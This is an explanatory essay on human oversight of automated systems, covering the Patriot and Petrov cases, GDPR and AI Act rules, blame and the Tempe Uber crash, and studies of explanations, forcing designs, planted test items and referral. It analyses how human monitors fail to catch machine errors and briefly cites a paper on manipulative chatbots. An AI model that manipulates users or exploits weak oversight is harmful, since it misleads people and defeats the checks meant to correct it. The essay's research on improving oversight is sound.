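American policy does not require a person to approve every use of force. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Under this standard, a commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a system on, and operators may then supervise it while it selects targets by itself. Defence against incoming missiles often has to work this way because they arrive too fast for anyone to deliberate over each one.

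Human approval can fail to catch a system's error. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing the jet's two airmen. The British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot.

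In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. But in Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile, so false alarms were likely, and a crew with a minute to decide and little evidence beyond the display could do little about them. Complacency may have played a part too, but even an attentive crew would have needed something besides the display to identify the aircraft.

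### Stanislav Petrov

Petrov had information besides the computer's warning, and he used it. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported with its highest level of confidence that one American missile had been launched, and then four more. Relations between the superpowers were very tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov could not launch missiles himself. His job was to report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

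In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons. His training had taught him to expect a massive American first strike, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles, although it could not have seen them so soon after a launch. None of this was part of the satellite system's calculation. Petrov checked its output against what he knew about American strategy and the system's weaknesses, a kind of check that nobody made on the white Corolla.

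Petrov was far from certain, however, and told the BBC in 2013 that the odds had been about even. A colleague with the same facts might have reported an attack. Petrov believed his civilian education had made him less inclined than the career soldiers around him to pass the warning on.

His success proves that a person can correct a dangerous system, but it is weak evidence of how often people do. Even if only 1 officer in 20 would have made the right decision, a test of one officer would succeed 5 percent of the time, so one success cannot rule out a rate that low. American officers also recognised false warnings of Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, after checking other sensors. If the three cases were comparable and independent, a true success rate of 37 percent would still produce three successes out of three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The sample is also biased, because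 a failure might have left nobody to record it.

Correctly dismissed false alarms, however many, do not show how often officers would dismiss a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would have done as well as Petrov that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack. To distinguish good judgment from a general reluctance to believe the alarm, someone would have to present officers with realistic true and false warnings, without telling them which were which, and count the mistakes.

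## What does the law ask of human overseers, and who is blamed when they fail?

Laws that require a human overseer mostly specify what that person must be able to do, such as interpret a score or stop a machine. They rarely specify how many errors the person must catch. When harm occurs anyway, prosecutors and courts have to decide how to divide the blame between the overseer and the people who built the system and designed the overseer's job.

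### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the main European rule on automated decisions about people. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual example is the automatic refusal of an online loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

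Because the rule contains the word "solely", an organisation might hope to escape it by having an employee approve each result. This is the legal motive for humanwashing mentioned earlier. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made the rule harder to escape in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

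The court disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one if it had made no decision, and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Creating such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court that had referred the case still had to decide whether German law provided one, and it had serious doubts.

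The judgment gives no figure for how much reliance is "strong". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description, in which an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score determines the outcome. A court would also need to know what the bank's staff would have done without the score, as with the agreement rates in Dane County.

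The GDPR also doesn't cover most police work on crime, which falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule. The judgment therefore doesn't directly settle whether a Spanish officer who accepts a VioGén risk level has made her own decision.

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The change had not taken effect by late January 2026 but has since done so, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

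An employee who clicks "approve" without looking would presumably fail the British test. But failing it has fewer consequences for a British organisation, because the strict limits now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. With other data, an organisation can let a computer make significant decisions if it informs people and lets them object, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. Until then, the law sets no minimum time for reviewing a file and no minimum number of times a reviewer must disagree with the computer.

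### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many that affect people's education, credit, asylum claims or criminal trials. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The provider, the company that develops the system, must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to take.

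Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do. The right-hand column applies them to the invented police form, on the assumption that the form counts as a high-risk system.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the police example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and detect anomalies | Know that 60 of every 100 repeat assaults happen to victims rated below "high", and notice if "high" ratings suddenly stop |
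| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that "medium" may seem right because the computer suggested it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that "high" means about 40 assaults in 100 similar cases |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Change "medium" to "high", or to "low" |
| (e) | Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | Switch it off and assess victims without it |

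Clause (a) demands a lot, given that few participants in the heart-sound trial reported without prompting that the AI had got worse. The "safe state" in clause (e) is easy to find for a risk form but much harder for a car in moving traffic. All five clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a particular system needs less than they describe.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, if legislators consider this disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to detention.

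The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed most of them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit and criminal justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. For certain systems that public authorities use, the deadline is 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

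These rules may not cover some risk scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think SCHUFA's scoring is unlikely to meet the Act's definition of an AI system. A simple form with fixed weights, like the invented one, might fall outside the definition for the same reason, although it could do as much harm as a more sophisticated program.

A provider can also decide that its own system isn't high-risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still give way to such a system. The physicians who diagnosed each heartbeat before seeing the AI's answer still gave up correct diagnoses. No authority checks the provider's classification before the system goes on sale.

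### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment on pretrial risk estimates with Chen, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. They take three approaches, and he finds a problem with each:

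- Some policies restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. An agency can satisfy them by adding a person who contributes very little.
- Some insist that officials remain free to depart from the computer's advice. They assume that officials use this freedom well, although overrides are often mistaken.
- Some require oversight to be meaningful, for instance through training or explanations of the output. There is little evidence that these measures enable people to catch errors.

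His argument that such policies legitimise flawed tools has four steps:

1. People object to a government tool because it may be inaccurate or unfair.
2. Officials answer that a person will review its output, and the tool goes into use.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policy expects of them, so the original objection still stands.
4. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who had the final say.

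In 2016 Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in the Wisconsin Supreme Court because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula was secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. The court did not require anyone to show that judges who read the warnings can give a secret score its proper weight.

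Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process. An agency that wanted to use the invented police form, for example, would have to test officers on realistic cases and publish how many wrong scores they corrected and how many right ones they overturned. It would not be enough to promise that officers can press "change".

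One objection is that this holds the algorithm to a standard that unaided officials never had to meet. No agency had to prove in advance that New York's bail judges could predict who would miss court. Delay can also do harm, since if the Colorado result is right, more children were injured every month that the risk score was not in use.

But Colorado also shows how an agency could meet the demand without waiting years. Its randomised trial produced the sort of evidence Green asks for while the county was already using the score. An agency could likewise adopt a tool as a trial and keep it only if the results are good.

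Some field evidence also weakens Green's third step as a general claim, because child-welfare workers in Colorado and Allegheny County seem to have used their scores with some skill. Other overseers, however, added more errors than they removed. This variation is a reason to test each arrangement where people will use it, as Green proposes, rather than assume that oversight works or that it doesn't.

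Public approval is a weaker safeguard than evidence, because voters may accept a tool that is harsh towards people they dislike, such as defendants or benefit claimants. The test results therefore need to be sound before the vote.

Governments have mostly continued to rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in recent American rules on AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and new state legislation.

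### Can anyone prove that oversight failed?

The AI Act requires "effective" oversight and names automation bias as a danger, which might seem to answer Green. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that anyone could easily enforce this part of it.

Laux and Ruschemeier's first concern is that the Act makes only the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The provider controls some causes of the bias, such as the design of the screen, but others, such as tiredness and workload, depend on the deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act doesn't mention automation bias in connection with this duty. A provider could therefore put a warning in the manual while the deployer gives the trained officer 300 files a day. Laux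 and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two duties together, so that deployers also have to deal with the causes they control.

They also point out that the Act doesn't mention the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A provider that worries only about automation bias may design its system to make overseers doubt it. That would be the wrong remedy for cardiologists who already ignore correct AI findings.

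Proof is a further difficulty. "Awareness" is a state of mind, and a lawsuit usually concerns one decision. Some invented numbers show why one decision reveals so little. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20 percent of wrong scores and one who defers to the computer misses 80 percent. A single miss could easily come from either. If a reviewer misses at least 8 out of 10 wrong scores, however, a careful reviewer is a very unlikely explanation. The chance of that is:

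45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

This is less than 1 in 10,000. A regulator with the full record may therefore be able to show what a victim with one file cannot. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine working conditions and time stamps. A log of 20-second approvals, like those officers described in Gaza, would be strong evidence that nobody had examined the files properly.

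The calculation depends on knowing which scores were wrong, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a hiring system picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interview. The provider has promised that no group's rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest rate. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer who let the result stand may have had good reasons. European discrimination law also doesn't rely on a fixed percentage. A court would struggle to establish that the overseer deferred to a faulty result when people can't agree on whether the result was faulty.

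Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers and deployers would then have to keep up with that research instead of just issuing a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier regard testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Without some testing, an organisation can formally comply while its reviewers miss most errors.

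Full compliance with the AI Act would not necessarily stop a decision from counting as automated under the GDPR. In Laux and Ruschemeier's view, a decision could still count as automated under the SCHUFA test if the score determined it, even if the overseer had real power to override the score and was fully aware of automation bias.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. She named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense.

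One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' errors. Elish applied Bainbridge's argument to the question of blame, pointing out that automation had left the pilots with little practice for such a moment.

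Some operators deserve the blame they receive, and the concept of a moral crumple zone doesn't cover them. A critic who applies it to someone has to show that the person had little real power to prevent the harm and that others with more power escaped responsibility.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had orders to watch the road, keep her hands near the steering wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency.

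The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened |
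|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | The system placed her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | It assumed that she was not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | It again assumed that she was not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | It still placed her outside the car's path |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | It again assumed that she was not moving |
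| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | It planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | It recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | It sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software discarded its record of her movement whenever it changed her classification, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something that had just appeared.

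Uber's engineers deliberately built in a one-second delay before braking. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software paused to check the hazard while the driver had a chance to take over, but it didn't alert her when the pause began. If the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after the pause, it was designed to slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The design relied on the driver in such emergencies, but it alerted her only when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

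Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told the NTSB in an early interview that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use. Phone records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television show. Her defence later argued that she had only been listening to it.

She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that surface. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a driver who takes a generous 2.5 seconds to react would stop within:

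19.7 × 2.5 + 19.7² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 71 metres

The car was about 74 metres from Herzberg 3.9 seconds before it hit her. A driver who noticed her by then could have stopped in time, and braking somewhat later would have reduced the force of the collision. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had deactivated Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Its cameras recorded the drivers, but it rarely checked the videos. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and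 that its self-driving unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

The changes Uber made after the crash suggest how much it could have done beforehand. It put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped the software from discarding its tracking record. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

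Only Vasquez was criminally charged. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog (2019) reported. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

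Tempe is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was the only person convicted, while the people who had removed the second driver and designed the braking delay faced no charges. But she could have stopped the car, and she had broken clear instructions. The boredom of a long watch doesn't fully explain her distraction, because the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB also acknowledged the company's part in the crash, but its findings are not legal verdicts, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

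The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it is typical, Uber could have expected it from some of its drivers and should have planned for it. That doesn't excuse the driver, who could also have prevented the death. Most people know not to look away from the road for five seconds at a time, even when they find the job dull.

### Should the overseer answer for the harm?

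The best argument for holding overseers responsible is that it can make them more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An overseer who knows that nobody will question an approval has less reason to read the case file. A victim's family may also want a person to explain what happened, which a computer can't do in the same way.

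Blame encourages better oversight only if the overseer has the means to do better. A threat of prison could hardly have helped the Patriot crew in Iraq identify the British jet. Blame can make decisions worse if, as Martínez Cristóbal argues, following the computer is the safer choice for an official. Punishing only misses can also lead overseers to raise many false alarms.

Blaming only the overseer weakens the designers' incentives as well. In an invented example, a second safety driver costs a company $50 per shift and reduces the chance of a fatal crash from 1 in 100,000 shifts to 1 in 500,000. If a death would cost the company $10 million, the second driver saves it:

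(0.00001 − 0.000002) × 10,000,000 = $80 per shift

The company should hire the second driver. But if the first driver takes most of the blame and a death costs the company only $2 million, the danger to pedestrians is the same but the saving falls to $16, so the company is better off leaving only one person in the car.

Responsibility can be shared, though. A fair rule would assign it according to what each party could have known and done. An overseer who had enough time, the relevant evidence and a working control but didn't look should be held responsible. An officer who spent her allotted two minutes on a file and missed something that takes twenty minutes to find should not, and whoever set the limit should be questioned instead. Logs of workloads and approval times can help show whether a reviewer was careless or overloaded.

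The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for a permit before testing self-driving cars. Each application would include a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and experts would evaluate it before the state granted the permit. Arizona had no such process at the time of the crash.

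## Do training, explanations or changes to the task make oversight work?

Overseers fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. Rafaela Vasquez could probably have prevented the Tempe crash by watching the road, but closer attention would have done little to help the Patriot crew in Iraq. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the invented police form and lists the remedies that mainly address each one.

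| Condition | What the police officer needs | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power (being able to change the outcome) | A "change" button that works, and patrols to send | A real right to override, enough time to use it |
| Epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation) | Evidence about the victim's danger and the form's weaknesses | Explanations, training, judging first, referral |
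| Self-control (being able to choose an action and carry it out) | Enough rest to concentrate on each file | Shorter shifts, smaller workloads |
| Fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly) | More concern for the victim than for avoiding paperwork | Better job design, accountability |

This sorting is rough, since training could help with all four conditions. But all four are necessary, so an officer who learns to spot wrong scores still can't protect anyone if her unit has no patrols. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because it varies from one job to another. An agency therefore has to test whether a remedy makes its reviewers correct more wrong scores, and how it affects the way they handle right ones.

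### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer spot faulty reasoning. For example, the police computer could list the points for each answer, including "threat to kill: no, 0 points". An officer who remembers that the victim was unsure about the threat would then see where the score might be wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested explanations on 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on 3 of every 12 questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive worker could notice that one was missing. Some workers were also given a "forcing" design, meant to make them think before accepting the suggestion.

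| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The explanations didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. The experiment can't show whether the explanations made things worse, because nobody received the AI's suggestions without one. Other research suggests that explanations make little difference on average. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

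Explanations may help if checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only under this condition. The list of points on the police form meets it, but the list can't reveal a danger that the form doesn't ask about. A highlighted patch on an X-ray may not meet it, because the doctor still has to interpret the X-ray.

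### Warnings and training

The AI Act requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias, and the simplest way to do this is to warn them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than people who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But in the third experiment, people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

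Training can let people practise on cases that the system got wrong. Sterz and colleagues think this can help people recognise such errors better in their real work, though they acknowledge that training has had inconsistent benefits. Seeing an AI fail early on can also make people less willing to follow its good advice. In signal detection terms, the training may have lowered their threshold for judging the system wrong without improving their ability to tell when it is wrong.

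Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong. Before training, reviewers correct 20 percent of the wrong scores and overturn 2 percent of the right ones, which removes 10 errors and adds 19. After training, both rates double. Reviewers now catch twice as many wrong scores, but the total number of errors has risen from 59 to 68. A test that used only wrong scores would show the improvement but not the added errors.

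Buçinca and colleagues tried the forcing designs because, in medical research they cite, checklists and other prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than lessons about bias did.

### Judging first

Their experiment tested three forcing designs. Depending on the design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an answer first, which they could then change. The effects of the three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

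As the table shows, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, correct answers fell from about 72 to 67 percent. People apparently rejected more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. A hospital that is mainly concerned about rare, serious AI errors might accept that trade-off.

However, staff might not like it. People who rated the system as more trustworthy and said they would like to use it frequently tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose the version its reviewers preferred could therefore end up with the less safe one.

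Later tests have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not improve results overall. AI Watchdog also cites a study in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, a task much closer to the police example than choosing ingredients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

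*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before or after they gave their own. The 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a system based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Some saw the AI's analysis first. Others worked through the case with conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also wrote a comparison of its analysis and the doctor's.

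| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI was usually good, so this trial provides little evidence about how well either order protects against a bad AI.

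Doctors in the study who used the AI for a second opinion gave it their own diagnoses first, and these seem to have influenced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI did. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's diagnoses.

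A doctor's change of mind is also hard to interpret. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, which suggests useful help. Others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves, which may be deference.

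Even where it doesn't improve accuracy, having reviewers judge first leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the score. If Spanish officers chose a risk level before VioGén showed one, the ministry could learn how much of their 95 percent agreement with the system comes from seeing its rating.

### Planted test items

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and rare objects are easy to miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when only 2 percent of images contain one than when 50 percent do. Many airports therefore add pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of some bags, and tell the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that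 under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass an examination before they return to work if they miss too many of these test images. At the airport they studied, screeners detected 88 percent of them.

Planted items also seem to improve the search itself. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T or an O among similar letters. In one of their experiments, with 32 students, planted targets raised the detection of real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without a detectable rise in false alarms. This suggests that the students became better at finding targets and not just more willing to report one, which is more than most remedies achieve. Becker and colleagues also list several fixes that had failed in earlier research, including making searchers wait before answering and showing them the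 areas they had not yet looked at.

The benefit was narrow, however. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters resembling the targets that the experimenters planted most often, but didn't inspect more letters. In another experiment, students who had seen planted examples of only one of the two targets became no better at finding the other. Likewise, a police force that planted only files with typing errors might train its officers to find typing errors, but they might still miss frightened victims who had denied a threat.

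Planted items also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and the ratings implied that about 34 percent showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay in plain view on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, their detection rate can stay high while their ability to find real weapons gets worse.

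Planting invented case files, some with correct risk scores and some with wrong ones, could supply some of the evidence that Green wants from agencies. Someone would have to remove these files before police sent a patrol to protect a victim who doesn't exist.

### Workload and the design of the job

Some reviewers don't have enough time. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a file properly, she can check 36 in six hours. If her station gives her 300, she has 72 seconds for each and can't call many victims. Shorter shifts are a sensible remedy for fading attention, since Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, but even a rested officer can't find out in 72 seconds what the victim was too frightened to say.

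In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students and researchers with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked 82 answers from student tests. They worked in groups of three and had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's, but they found this frustrating and concluded that they couldn't finish.

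The groups then designed their own software on paper. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand where the AI was weak, contribute something worthwhile, and have contact with colleagues. Two groups removed the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual tests because the buttons prompted reviewers to mark every test again. Other groups added reminders to take breaks, or sorted the tests so that reviewers could concentrate on special cases.

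These wishes matter because a bored reviewer who considers the job pointless is unlikely to do it well. But the workshops didn't test whether the designs helped reviewers catch more errors. Some groups asked for a friendly, human-like AI to discuss the marks with, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. One participant felt bad about taking marks away from students, and another found it more satisfying to rescue students whom the AI had failed unfairly. Reviewers like these may correct marks that are too harsh but leave ones that are too lenient.

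Accountability can also motivate people, though Sterz and colleagues share the worry that having to justify every override discourages good ones. Rewards for accuracy have limits too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment with more than 800 people in which AI advice reduced the share of answers where people suspended judgment by 30 percentage points. Raising the stakes didn't make people more willing to suspend judgment again, although it recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. This matters if an organisation expects uncertain reviewers to ask a colleague, because they may no longer feel uncertain once the computer has given an answer.

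### Referring only the uncertain cases

The computer can also decide the cases in which it has high confidence and refer the rest to a person, who then has more time for each. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong and that the computer has low confidence in 200 scores, including 30 of the wrong ones. The reviewer has 1,000 minutes and, for simplicity, never overturns a correct score.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 200 uncertain ones |
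|---|---|---|
| Time per file | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Wrong scores she sees | 50 | 30 |
| Share of these she corrects | 20% | 60% |
| **Wrong scores corrected** | **10** | **18** |
| **Wrong scores left** | **40** | **32** |

Referral corrects more errors with the same amount of work. But 20 of the 32 remaining errors are in files that she never opens, so even a perfect reviewer could not correct them. The computer assigns high confidence to its wrong answers in these files, perhaps because nobody entered the fact that would have lowered it. A system that referred only uncertain warnings would not have consulted Petrov, because the Soviet satellite system assigned high confidence to its warning that night.

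Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to referral. The computer produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95 percent probability. It acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made people more accurate on certain tasks. However, the guarantee holds only on average, over cases like those used to set it up. About 1 set in 20 can still leave out the right answer, and if such a set has only one answer, the computer acts on it without anyone reviewing it.

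Good evidence supports referral in medicine. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar in which AI help did not improve the performance of 227 radiologists on average. The help worked best when the doctor was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI advice did harm. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and doctors should read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

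Large screening trials have divided work between AI and doctors. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, trials such as MASAI, a Swedish study of breast screening, reduced radiologists' workload by up to 44 percent in some settings without a meaningful loss of detection. In MASAI, the AI assigned most mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two. A person still read every mammogram, so even a confident mistake by the AI left one human check in place.

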